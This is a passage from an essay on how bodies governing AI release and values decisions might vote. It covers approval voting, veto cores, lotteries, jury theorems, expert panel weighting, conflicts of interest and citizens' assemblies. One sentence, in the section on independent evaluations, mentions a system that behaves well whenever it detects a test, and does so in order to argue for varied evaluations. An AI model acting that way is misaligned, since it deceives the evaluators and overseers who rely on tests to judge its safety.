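Several features of AI decisions could produce such groups. "Restricted release" may mean a full-strength system for a few vetted customers or a weakened one for everybody. A delegate who mainly fears misuse may prefer the vetted customers, while one who mainly fears concentrated power may prefer the weakened public version, and neither option is simply more cautious. Commercial and military interests lead to still other rankings. Decisions about a system's values are probably worse, because answers to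 a moral question often have no natural order. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) warns that naive ways of combining people's preferences or judgements can produce cycles or logically inconsistent conclusions.

Majority votes can be inconsistent even on yes-or-no questions if the questions are linked. Suppose three members agree to release a system only if its tests were adequate and the remaining risk is acceptable. One answers yes to both, one accepts only the tests, and one accepts only the risk. A majority finds the tests adequate and a majority finds the risk acceptable, but a majority opposes release. The founders would have to say in advance whether the body votes on the reasons or on the conclusion.

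Brandt reports in *Practical Preferential Voting Rules* that with four options there is a Condorcet winner at least 82% of the time if every ranking is equally likely, an assumption he calls unrealistic. Cycles should be rarer than this suggests if most delegates roughly agree on which options are more cautious, though blocs with the motives described above could make them more frequent. When different majorities form on different questions, members who lose on one question can expect to win on another, and so have more reason to stay. *Complexities of Majority Voting* touches on this advantage in noting that such complexities may make majority rule less problematic as an institution.

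### Approval as majority consent

Cycles come from comparing options in pairs, so one response is to stop making those comparisons. Prasad argues that majority rule should mean the consent of a majority, and that approval voting is the way to measure that consent.

He starts from the standard arguments for simple majority between two options, including May's theorem and the Rae-Taylor theorem. He holds that these arguments do not extend to pairwise majorities among three or more options, because of Condorcet cycles. He then offers another interpretation of majority rule, based on consent, which has a long history. He quotes Rousseau, for whom the assembly asks whether a proposed law conforms to the general will, not whether it conforms better than the present law. On this view, each option is like a contract that a voter is willing or unwilling to sign.

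The option a majority prefers can differ from the one everyone would consent to. In Prasad's example, two of three friends prefer pepperoni pizza to cheese but would eat either, while the third will eat only cheese.

Prasad's remaining premises are technical. Approval totals are numbers, so they cannot form a cycle, and one option's total does not depend on the marks for another. In his working paper *A Re-Interpretation of the Normative Foundations of Majority Rule* (2019), he generalises four standard defences of majority rule on this basis. For May's theorem, he finds that a version of approval voting satisfies May's four conditions and independence while restricting the permitted preferences as little as possible.

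The premise about pairwise majorities is too strong. Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, extended May's theorem in the opposite direction by proving that, where a strict Condorcet winner exists, only the rule that picks it satisfies anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and a version of independence. So a May-style argument can support either rule if it excludes the preferences that cause trouble for that rule.

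Jameson Quinn, who studies voting methods, objected that Prasad's version excludes some preferences. Quinn argued that the working paper treats an approval ballot as a full statement of the voter's preferences in order to fit approval voting into Arrow's conditions. A delegate who marks both full and restricted release then counts as indifferent between them, even if she strongly prefers one. Quinn thought that if Arrow's conditions suit a voting method only under such an assumption, theorists should look for better conditions. Prasad replied that he had adopted Arrow's and Riker's assumptions for the sake of argument, to show that even someone who accepts them would arrive at approval voting as majority rule.

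That reply fairly defends the paper's logic, but a governing body still has a practical problem. Independence holds only if delegates keep marking the same options when the list changes. Suppose everyone marks only their first choice, full release wins with 40 marks, and the developer then withdraws the restricted release. The 25 delegates who had marked it are unlikely to hand in blank ballots. If they mark hold instead, hold wins with 60, so removing a losing option has changed the result. Approval voting would work better if the body defined beforehand what a mark means, for example that the delegate judges the option to meet a published safety standard.

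With a standard of that kind, an approval becomes a judgement that can be right or wrong, which brings in another of Prasad's arguments. He holds that approval voting tends to choose the proposal most likely to be right. Brams and Kilgour (2011), in *When Does Approval Voting Make the “Right Choices”?*, tested this claim. If a proposal is right with probability $p$ and voters judge it correctly with average probability $q$, the expected share who approve it is

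$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)=1-q+p(2q-1).$$

If $q$ is the same for every proposal and above one half, this share rises with $p$, and Prasad's claim holds on average. The claim can fail if some proposals are harder to judge than others. In Brams and Kilgour's example, one proposal has an 80% chance of being right and voters judge it correctly 55% of the time, so it gets 53% approval. Another has only a 70% chance of being right, but voters judge it correctly 75% of the time, so it gets 60%.

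The formula also implies, more worryingly for new technology, that approval moves towards 50% as $q$ falls towards one half, whatever the merits of the proposal. Suppose one release plan has a 20% chance of being right and voters can barely judge it, while another has a 30% chance and voters can judge it well. The first would win, with 47% approval to the second's 40%. A body that uses approval voting therefore has good reason to require the winning option to reach a minimum level of approval.

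### Ruling options out

Setting a minimum level of approval means asking which options are acceptable at all, rather than which one should win. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study that question in general in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*. Each voter reports how much they value every option and which ones they consent to. The procedure returns the options that society consents to, which may be all or none of them. A later step makes the final choice among those options.

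They give three grounds for excluding an option: too few voters consent to it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists. A fixed threshold, such as consent from half the voters, excludes options with too little consent. For the second ground, they adapt an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin into what they call the disapproval veto core. A group of $s$ voters out of $n$ can block an option if none of them consents to it and the share of all options that they all prefer to it exceeds $1-s/n$. This threshold falls as the group grows, so larger groups can block more options.

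With three options, any group of more than a third of the delegates can block an option that all its members rank last and refuse. If each of the 100 delegates consents to their first two choices, a threshold of half excludes full release, which has 40 consents, and keeps hold, which has 60. The veto core also excludes hold, because the 40 delegates who rank it last are more than a third. Only restricted release remains, and since everyone consents to it, it is also the clearly better option on the third ground.

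Dong and colleagues favour a variant, the approval-weighted veto core, which measures a blocking group against the number of voters who consent to the option instead of against all voters. It guarantees that every surviving option has the consent of at least half, without doubling the power of very small groups. In the three-bloc cycle, though, no option survives if each bloc refuses its last choice. Each option then has one opponent for every two supporters, which is enough opposition to block it. Under the original veto core all three survive, because a bloc of exactly one third is just too small to block. Neither result helps a governing body choose, and the body cannot really choose nothing, because a system that nobody agrees to release stays on hold.

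Their experiments suggest that these differences matter when the rules are applied to real opinions. One of their five datasets contains 319 cases in which people ranked four AI-generated answers to ethical prompts and could flag answers as unacceptable. In 50 cases, a simple majority threshold accepted an answer that a minority should have been able to block. In 52, the original veto core accepted an answer without majority consent. The approval-weighted version never did either. The participants were judging a model's answers, so the results are more relevant to decisions about a system's values than to release decisions.

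The analysis assumes that voters tell the truth, but delegates with a blocking minority might be tempted to lie. If the 35 who favour hold pretended that restricted release, the compromise, was their last choice and unacceptable, the original veto core would exclude it. The 40 supporters of full release would still block hold, and the 25 remaining delegates would be too few to block full release alone. The only acceptable option would then be full release, which is the real last choice of the 35.

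### Strength of feeling and the use of chance

Quadratic voting records how much members care about a motion, whereas consent only separates the acceptable from the unacceptable. Each member receives a budget of credits to spend across many motions, and casting $v$ votes on one motion takes $v^2$ credits. Each additional vote on a motion takes more credits than the last, so members spend heavily only where they care most. A country that faced a particular danger from one system could save its credits for the decision about that system.

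The main weakness of quadratic voting is collusion. One member spends 100 credits to cast ten votes, while ten members who cast one vote each spend 10 credits in total. A powerful state that could direct nine allies would get the same influence for a tenth of the credits. States already vote in blocs, so this would be a serious problem in an international body.

Other rules use chance to give minorities some power. The simplest draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice, which would give full release a 40% chance among the 100 delegates. *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) presents a subtler rule called MaxParC (Maximal Partial Consensus). Each voter rates every option from 0 to 100. A rating of 36 means that the voter will approve the option if fewer than 36% of all voters do not approve it. The rule calculates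 who approves what, then draws a ballot at random and adopts the most widely approved option among those that voter approves.

These conditional ratings reward compromise. If all 100 delegates rate restricted release even slightly positively, and rate nothing else positively except their own favourite, restricted release is certain to win. If the 35 who favour hold refuse to support restricted release, the other 65 can still unite behind it by rating it above 35. It then has a 65% chance of winning, and hold has a 35% chance. Nobody in the coalition risks giving up a favourite for a compromise that others then abandon.

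The drawback is that any group can secure a chance of success in proportion to its size, however dangerous its choice. Five of the 100 delegates could guarantee full release a 5% chance at every vote. After 14 such votes, the draw would more likely than not have released at least one system in full. If a full release included the weights, no later vote could reverse it. Heitzig and colleagues recommend such methods only for frequent decisions that "are not momentous". In their experiment, participants in the majority strongly preferred majoritarian voting, so the members with the most votes would probably resist the rule.

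Maximal lotteries, which Brandt describes, use chance in fewer cases. They choose the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise draw among the options with probabilities set so that no expected majority prefers another lottery. In the cycle that 11 delegates created, this rule would give full release a 58% chance, even though 49 of the 100 delegates rank it last. When a cycle arises over a decision that cannot be undone, holding the system and voting again after more tests would be safer.

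## Expert panels

More tests help a governing body only if somebody can judge the results. Whether a system will stay within its permissions is a factual question that most diplomats would be poorly placed to answer. A body might therefore give that question to a panel of experts and decide the rest itself. The main mathematical argument for trusting a panel over a single adviser is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785.

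### Condorcet's theorem

The theorem applies to a statement that is either true or false, such as "this system will stay within its permissions". It has three conditions:

- Competence: each expert judges correctly with the same probability $p$, which is above one half.
- Independence: whether one expert is right has no bearing on whether another is.
- Honesty: each expert votes for the answer they believe.

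If all three hold, the chance that the majority is right rises toward 100% as the panel grows, counting only panels with an odd number of members to avoid ties. If each expert is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time on a panel of three, 90% on a panel of nine, and 98% on a panel of 25. If the experts do worse than chance, a larger panel makes the majority less likely to be right. When each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time on a panel of nine and 15% on a panel of 25.

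An expert's average accuracy can also be misleading. If one system in ten is unsafe, an expert who approves everything is right 90% of the time but never catches a dangerous system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a stricter version of the theorem, in which experts must beat chance whatever the facts are. For a release decision, they must beat chance on both safe and unsafe systems.

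Prasad (2019), in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, argues that Condorcet's result was the basis of the first mathematical model of an intelligence explosion, in which accelerating knowledge and technology radically change humanity. Condorcet reasoned that citizens would make better collective decisions if they were more honest, independent, informed and numerous. Those decisions would improve schooling and medicine, which would raise both $p$ and the population, and so improve the next decisions. He therefore wanted universal schooling and votes for everyone regardless of race or sex. He also wanted people to vote by mail, because he feared that large meetings would create factions.

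Prasad is somewhat generous in calling this a model of an explosion. The theorem describes a probability that levels off just below 1, and the acceleration comes from a feedback loop that the theorem does not include. Condorcet described the historical acceleration in a sketch and promised proofs in a longer work, but he died in prison in 1794 before writing it.

Prasad also sees a use for Condorcet's ideas in choosing an AI system's values. Condorcet thought that moral claims, like physical ones, had some probability of being true, and that many people together could judge them more reliably than one person. But nobody can check whether voters do better than chance on a moral question. More modestly, a panel could judge whether a model meets a written standard of conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that jury theorems need only a standard of correctness that does not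 depend on the vote, and that people can construct such a standard beforehand.

### Giving better experts more votes

The earlier formula for weighting members of different ability becomes simpler if the two answers are equally likely beforehand, the two kinds of mistake are equally costly, and each expert recognises safe and unsafe systems equally well. If the experts also err independently, the best rule gives an expert of reliability $p$ the weight

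$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and adopts the answer with the greater total weight. An expert who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, one who is right 60% of the time has 0.41, and one who guesses has zero. An expert who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so the body should count that vote for the other side. (These weights are half those in the earlier formula, which makes no difference to a majority.)

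Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the example of two experts who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five would be right 87.7% of the time, less often than one of the best experts alone, but a weighted vote would be right 92.7% of the time. In the weighted vote, the two strong experts decide whenever they agree, and the three weaker ones break the tie when they disagree.

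An expert's weight stays the same whoever else is on the panel, but the expert's influence on the result can change abruptly. With three experts who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the best rule lets the third decide alone. If the first improves to 65%, the best rule becomes a simple majority. A modest mistake about one person's reliability could therefore lead a body to choose the wrong rule. The mistake would do little harm here, because a simple majority of the original three is right 67% of the time, compared with 70% for the third alone.

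Once a new body has some past results, it can start to estimate these reliabilities. Berend and Kontorovich (2013) study this problem in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. But short records are unreliable. An expert who is right 80% of the time has a 21% chance of scoring at least 90% over twenty cases, and would then get at least 1.6 times the weight they deserve. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the record contains no useful cases. An expert who has always predicted that a release would not cause one has a perfect score, but anyone could get the same score by making that prediction every time without reading the test reports.

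Shapley and Grofman suggest asking the experts to rate one another when there is no record of their past predictions. A body could also ask candidates to forecast things it will soon be able to check, such as whether a system will pass a particular test. This would identify people who are consistently wrong about current systems, but it would be weaker evidence of how well the others would judge a superintelligent one.

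The people who set the weights can be wrong too. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) models judges who rate experts without knowing their true reliability. In one example, five experts are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. A simple majority is right 82% of the time, and perfect weights raise this to 90% by letting the best expert decide. If the weights come from a judge who is right only 60% of the time and rates each expert by how often the two would agree, the panel is still right 89.8% of the time. That judge underrates the best expert but ranks the five in the right order.

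In their simulations, having more than one judge rarely helped, and in some cases a poor judge could do enough damage that it was better to have none. A governing body could avoid formal weights, but somebody would still have to choose the panel, and that choice gives everyone left off it a weight of zero.

### Nine experts and one test report

The judgments of a real panel's members are unlikely to be independent, even if the members never speak to each other, because they will have read the same evidence and trained in the same methods.

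Suppose every expert on a panel relies on the same evaluation of the system, which is misleading 5% of the time. Each expert reaches the right answer with probability 0.9 when the evaluation is sound and 0.1 when it is misleading, so each is right 86% of the time overall. The table compares this panel with one whose members are equally reliable but err independently.

| Experts | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, one shared evaluation |
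|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 7.5% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 5.1% |
| 25 | Less than 0.001% | 5.0% |

No panel size brings the error below 5% in the last column. Adding experts cancels out individual mistakes in reading the evaluation, but also makes the majority more likely to follow the evaluation when it is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives a general version of this limit.

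Experts who give numerical estimates, such as the probability that a safeguard will fail, face a similar limit. According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, $J$ experts whose errors have correlation $\rho$ are worth

$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.3, forty experts are worth only about three independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number would be worth no more than two.

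A body would do better to pay for more evaluations than for more experts. Suppose three teams evaluate the system separately, each evaluation is misleading 5% of the time, and three of the nine experts read each one. A simple majority of the nine is then wrong 1.9% of the time, compared with 5.1% when all nine read the same evaluation. Taking a majority within each group and then a majority of the three groups lowers the error rate to 1.6%. For experts whose errors are correlated, Shapley and Grofman recommend a similar method that treats each bloc as a single voter and weights it by its reliability.

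The three evaluations must also have different weaknesses, because a system that behaves well whenever it detects a test could mislead all three teams at once, however little contact they have. One team might examine the system's internal workings while another attacks its safeguards.

Discussion makes experts' judgements more alike, which is why Condorcet distrusted large meetings. But it also lets an expert who has noticed a flaw in the evaluation tell the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that deliberation usually improves judgements, though members can also spread misleading evidence. A panel could get much of the benefit of both independent judgement and discussion by having members write down their judgements, discuss them, and then vote in secret. If the vote differs greatly from the written judgements, the governing body should ask what changed the members'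 minds.

### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

As the earlier three-member example showed, majorities can contradict themselves when one question depends on others. This can also happen on a panel of three experts who agree that a system should be released only if the tests are valid and the safeguards hold.

| | Tests valid? | Safeguards hold? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
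| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Majority voting on logically connected propositions can give a panel inconsistent judgements even when each expert's judgements are consistent. This is called the discursive dilemma, and in 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that it is not limited to simple majority voting. They considered rules that accept any consistent set of judgements from each expert, treat all experts alike, and decide every proposition in the same way, based only on the votes on that proposition. No such rule always gives a complete and consistent set of group judgements.

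The table is enough to prove this for three experts. Two of them accept "the tests are valid", two accept "the safeguards hold", and two accept "these are not both true". Since each proposition has two votes, a rule that meets the conditions must accept all three or reject all three. The panel contradicts itself if it accepts all three, and also if it rejects them, because it would then hold that the tests are invalid and the safeguards fail, but also that the tests are valid and the safeguards hold.

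A panel can avoid contradicting itself by leaving some questions undecided. If it accepts a proposition only when more than two thirds of the experts vote for it, it can never accept three propositions that can't all be true, because at least one expert would have to contradict themselves by voting for all three. But the panel will then sometimes have no answer, and the governing body will fall back on its default.

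The other solution is to vote on only some of the propositions. The panel can vote on the conclusion alone, or it can vote on the two reasons and derive the conclusion from the results. To compare these procedures, suppose there are nine experts, each independently right about each reason 80% of the time.

| Procedure | Releases approved when both conditions hold | Releases approved when exactly one condition fails |
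|---|---|---|
| Vote on the conclusion, five votes needed | 81% | 0.7% |
| Vote on each reason, five votes needed | 96% | 1.9% |
| Vote on each reason, six votes needed | 84% | 0.3% |

When release is justified, an expert will vote for it only if they are right about both the tests and the safeguards, and only 64% of experts will be. Voting on each reason separately lets the group correct mistakes about one independently of mistakes about the other. With five votes needed, this method approves more justified releases than a vote on the conclusion, but also more unjustified ones. With six votes needed, it approves more justified releases and fewer unjustified ones than the vote on the conclusion.

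An expert panel can vote directly on whether to release an AI system, or it can vote separately on each reason that bears on the decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voting on the reasons tends to work better when the experts are mainly competent on those reasons, and voting on the conclusion when they are mainly competent on the conclusion. For AI systems, a specialist in testing methods and a security engineer may each understand one part well, which favours voting on the reasons. The developer also learns from the separate votes what to fix. But if the list of reasons leaves out a danger, experts who have noticed it have no direct way to vote against release.

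Voting on the reasons also makes it easier for a few members to manipulate the result. In the three-expert example, release goes ahead although two experts oppose it. Expert 2 could block it by voting that the tests are invalid while believing they are valid. Publishing an explanation for each vote would make this riskier, because other specialists could check the explanations.

### Who appoints a panel and what follows from its verdict

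The largest official panel on AI is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel, which has forty members. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed the members and the General Assembly appointed them. The panel first met in March 2026. It summarises existing research in annual reports and can issue shorter briefs between them.

Governments disagreed about how independent of them the panel should be. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for 134 developing countries, says those countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any government influence. The two sides largely agreed that the panel should be independent of technology companies, but four of its forty members work mainly for large American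 ones.

The founding resolution also did not set out how the panel would adopt its rules of procedure. In the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, a plenary of all member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. Governments also help choose the questions and approve the summaries, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. This gives governments some reason to accept the findings, but the process is slow. A climate assessment takes six or seven years, far too long for a decision about a new AI model.

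*The UN's New AI Panel* (2026), an opinion article in Fair Observer, criticizes the panel for neglecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. It also asks how the UN chose the experts and warns that governments may cite the panel's reports widely without acting on them. The last point seems the most serious for a governing body, because even accurate findings do little good if nobody has to respond to them.

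The panel in a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI would have had more direct power. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology had long depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the arrangement to 2019. He cites a December 2024 press report that the companies had adopted a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit.

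In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI changed the procedure for declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it (Microsoft, 2025). Verification would end the companies' revenue-sharing agreement and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030. The announcement did not state how many experts would sit on the panel, who would appoint them or how many would have to agree. The panel could act only after OpenAI made a declaration, so OpenAI controlled when a review could begin.

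The arrangement appears to have ended before the panel ever gave a verdict. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. In April, however, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so they no longer depend on a verdict. Willison inferred that the AGI clause was dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that it was gone. The April announcement does not mention the panel or the rights to research methods, so it does not completely rule out some remaining role for the panel.

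Drug regulation has a longer record of expert votes. The US Food and Drug Administration often asks committees of outside experts to vote on new drugs, but it does not have to follow their advice. In November 2020 one committee voted on whether a single favourable trial could serve as the primary evidence that aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, was effective. Ten members voted no, none voted yes, and one was uncertain. The agency approved the drug the following June because it reduced protein deposits in the brain, a justification the committee had not voted on. The rules of a governing body could limit its freedom to overrule experts without making their votes binding, for example by requiring it to publish its reasons whenever it released a system against their advice.

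### Experts with an interest in the answer

The AGI panel would have ruled on a question in which OpenAI and Microsoft had opposite financial interests. Many of the people who know most about advanced systems work for, or own shares in, the companies that build them. A release panel would therefore have to decide whether such people may vote.

Two biased members can greatly increase the chance that a panel of nine approves an unsafe system. In the earlier example, where each member spots an unsafe system 70% of the time, a simple majority approves 9.9% of such systems. If two of the nine vote for release whatever the evidence, that rises to 35%. Without those two, the seven honest experts would approve 12.6%.

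The usual objection to excluding company experts is that the panel would know too little. If the two insiders are honest and right 90% of the time, including them lowers the error rate from 12.6% to 5.0%. In this example, including them is worthwhile only if the chance that both will vote for release whatever the evidence is below about 25%. The founders would have to guess that chance, and it could well be higher when a company's value depends on the decision.

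An expert panel could let company experts present evidence and answer questions without giving them a vote. The panel would then get much of their knowledge, though they could still mislead it by leaving out unfavourable results. Independent evaluators with direct access to the system would make that harder.

Another reply is that nobody in the field is free of interests. Companies fund a large share of AI research, so a university professor may depend on them too, and a prominent critic may lose standing by admitting that a system is safe. That is a good reason to require everyone to disclose their interests, but a grant from years ago is still a weaker conflict than a salary from the company whose system is under review. A rule against experts voting on their employer's system would also have to cover rivals' systems, because they may gain if a rival is delayed.

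Founders might instead balance the biases by appointing two members who always favour release and two who always oppose it. Their votes cancel out, so the other five decide and approve an unsafe system 16% of the time. That is much better than leaving two biased members unopposed, but filling the four seats with honest experts as able as the other five would bring the error rate back down to 9.9%.

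## Citizens' assemblies and open consultation

A governing body could draw some of its judges at random from the public instead of balancing biased experts against one another. Few people work for an AI company or have much money in one, so randomly chosen judges would seldom have a large stake in a release decision. A citizens' assembly is a group drawn by lot that hears evidence, deliberates, and then recommends or decides. Ancient Athens filled its Council of 500 by lot, and governments have revived the method in recent decades. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and a leading advocate of citizens' assemblies, cites an OECD report that found close to 600 cases (Landemore 2023).

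A citizens' assembly could help set the voting threshold without judging test results. A forum post of August 2026, *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, recommends assemblies for questions about values and acceptable risk but not for technical diagnosis. In the earlier example of nine experts voting on whether to release a system, the best threshold depended on how many times worse an unsafe release is than a wrongful delay. Experts have no special authority over that ratio. Each assembly member could name a figure, and the governing body could adopt the median, which no single member could shift far by exaggerating. If the median fell between 75 and 700, the experts would need seven votes to approve a release.

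### Drawing the members

A purely random draw can miss small groups. If a group makes up a share $s$ of the population, an assembly of $n$ people contains none of its members with probability

$$(1-s)^n.$$

A randomly selected assembly of 100 people has a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of including no one from a group that makes up 1% of the population. The assembly would need 299 members to bring that chance below 5%.

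Random selection can also produce an assembly whose majority disagrees with the public. Suppose 55% of the public opposes a release and assembly members vote as they would have at home. An assembly of 100 would still produce a majority for release about 13% of the time. Requiring 60 votes for release would cut this to 0.2%, but it would also block 82% of releases that 55% of the public supports. With 1,000 members and a simple majority, the assembly would depart from the public's view less than 0.1% of the time, whether 55% of the public opposed the release or supported it. Adding members therefore works better than raising the threshold, though it costs more.

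Organisers protect small groups by stratifying the draw. They divide the population by characteristics such as age or region and give each part its share of the seats, so a group that is 1% of the population gets one seat in 100. However, combining even a few characteristics can produce more groups than there are seats. Two sexes, four age bands, four levels of education and five regions make 160 combinations, so organisers often set a separate quota for each characteristic instead.

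Quotas cannot correct for differences that nobody measures. Most people invited to an assembly decline, and those who accept may differ from the rest. Suppose 40% of the public is worried about AI, and 6% of worried people accept an invitation, compared with 2% of everyone else. Two thirds of the volunteers will be worried, and quotas for age and region may do little to change that. Organisers could ask about attitudes to AI during recruitment and stratify by the answers, but they would have to guess which attitudes matter.

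### From evidence to a vote

Members usually start by hearing specialists and interested parties, whom they can question. They then discuss the evidence in small groups, draft recommendations, revise them together and vote on the final text. Whoever picks the witnesses and writes the briefing has a good deal of influence over the result.

Taiwan used a version of this in 2024 to decide how to respond to AI-generated scam advertisements that impersonated well-known people. Audrey Tang, the country's digital minister at the time, recounts that organisers texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what should be done. They chose 447 volunteers in proportions that matched the population. The members met online in 44 groups of about ten. An AI system showed each group a transcript, summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet people to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. A group could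 put forward a proposal only if all its members could live with it, and Tang says this kept the most drastic proposals from advancing.

The arithmetic supports that claim. If half the population could live with a proposal, and nobody changed their mind, the chance that all ten people at a random table would accept it is 0.1%. Even if all 44 tables considered it, the chance that at least one would pass it on is 4%. A proposal acceptable to 90% of people would pass at about 15 of the 44 tables. Requiring unanimity at each table filters out proposals that many people dislike without letting one stubborn person block the whole assembly.

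Requiring a decision to satisfy ten randomly chosen people is less suitable when the right answer may be drastic. The group would find it hard to accept either a complete halt to a dangerous training run or an unrestricted release of a safe system, but would easily accept a compromise, even if it was the worst of the three options.

According to Tang, 85% of Taiwan's assembly backed measures that included labelling unsigned advertisements as probable scams and making platforms liable for losses. The legislature then passed a law with support from several parties. Tang is not a neutral source, and measures against fraud are easy to agree on because almost nobody defends fraud. A decision to withhold a profitable system would face much stronger opposition.

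### A global assembly on the pace of AI

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators continuous access to its systems, much like an employee's. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI within hours. Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that agreement among chief executives will not stop the race. American companies and officials object to binding rules, arguing that China would win if they slowed down, and the American and Chinese governments each fear that restraint would give the other an advantage.

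Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game based on a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but the stag then escapes. Every hunter would rather share the stag, so a hunter leaves only after losing confidence that the others will stay.

Suppose six companies each gain 10 if all of them slow down. A company that races gets 4 whatever the others do, and one that slows down while any other races gets nothing. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the chance that all five rivals will do the same is above 40%. If each rival is 80% likely to slow down, independently of the others, that chance is 33%, so the company races. If each is 90% likely to, the chance is 59%, so the company slows down. A modest rise in trust can therefore change the outcome even if there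 is no penalty for racing.

Landemore and Tang think the companies need verification and a witness whom every side finds credible. The evaluators could provide the verification, but the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply, so their reports cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose that the witness be a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

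An assembly that only reports what it finds would need fewer powers than a regulator. It would have to see the evaluators' findings, question the evaluators and the companies' staff, apply thresholds that the companies had not written, and publish its conclusions without anyone's permission. It could hear sensitive details in private, as long as its conclusions were public. For the assembly to set the pace of development, companies and governments would also have to agree beforehand that a particular finding would trigger a pause, and decide what share of the members had to support that finding.

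Governments may not see the race as a stag hunt. If a company that raced while the other five slowed down would gain 12 instead of 4, racing would be the better choice whatever the others did. A credible witness could then make matters worse by confirming to the racer that its rivals had stopped. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader, and so is worth less than a shared slowdown. They may well be right, but the assembly can help only if the American and Chinese governments believe this.

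Independence from governments would also be hard to achieve. Nobody could recruit a random sample of Chinese citizens without Beijing's consent, and members might fear the consequences of a vote that their government disliked. Secret ballots would help, but governments might still suspect each other of coaching their citizens. The organisers would first have to decide which population to sample.

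A company could set up an assembly sooner, alongside its own board. Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* describes a related idea from Isabelle Ferreras, who wants workers to have a significant role in corporate decisions, with shareholders and investors. An assembly would extend such a role to people outside the company. Under the White House accord, a board committee will receive the external auditor's report. The assembly could also receive this report and have the right to delay a release by, say, 60 days while it questioned the directors. The board could abolish the assembly when it became inconvenient, unless the company's charter or a law protected it.

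### Asking everyone who wants to answer

As Tang has noted, even an assembly of 10,000 people drawn from the whole world would leave most of humanity uninvited, so other people need some way to contribute. An open consultation lets anyone take part, but the participants select themselves.

A large number of responses does not correct for that. In the earlier example, 40% of the public was worried about AI, but two thirds of the volunteers were. If 81,000 people responded in the same proportions, the consultation would put the worried share at 67%, with a margin of sampling error of only a third of a percentage point. A random sample of 1,000 would have a margin of about three points, but its estimates would centre on the correct figure of 40%.

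The number 81,000 comes from a real project. In August 2026 Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, listed several attempts by AI companies to gather public views, including these:

| Project | Participants | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Discussed harassment in virtual reality in small online groups |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Supplied principles for a model's behaviour |
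| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time, in several countries | Discussed generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | Told an AI interviewer how they used AI and what they hoped for |

Meta ran its 2022 forum with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which specialises in deliberative polls. The political scientist James Fishkin originated the method in 1988. Organisers survey a sample, let its members study and discuss the subject, and then ask the same questions again. The difference between the two surveys indicates how people's views change after some reflection, which an ordinary poll cannot measure.

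Anthropic's 2023 project, Collective Constitutional AI, went furthest towards changing a model. Participants proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals, and researchers trained a model on the result. Landemore reports that this model's answers were less biased in some areas than those of a model trained on Anthropic's own principles. This is good evidence that public input need not make a model worse, but weaker evidence that the public governs anything, because Anthropic chose the method and was free to ignore the outcome. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 came from a small internal team, with advice from outside experts and the model itself.

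OpenAI's record is similar. In 2023 it funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. In August 2025 OpenAI reported on a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. It found that respondents mostly agreed with its published rules. The company decided which disagreements to act on and changed some of the rules in response.

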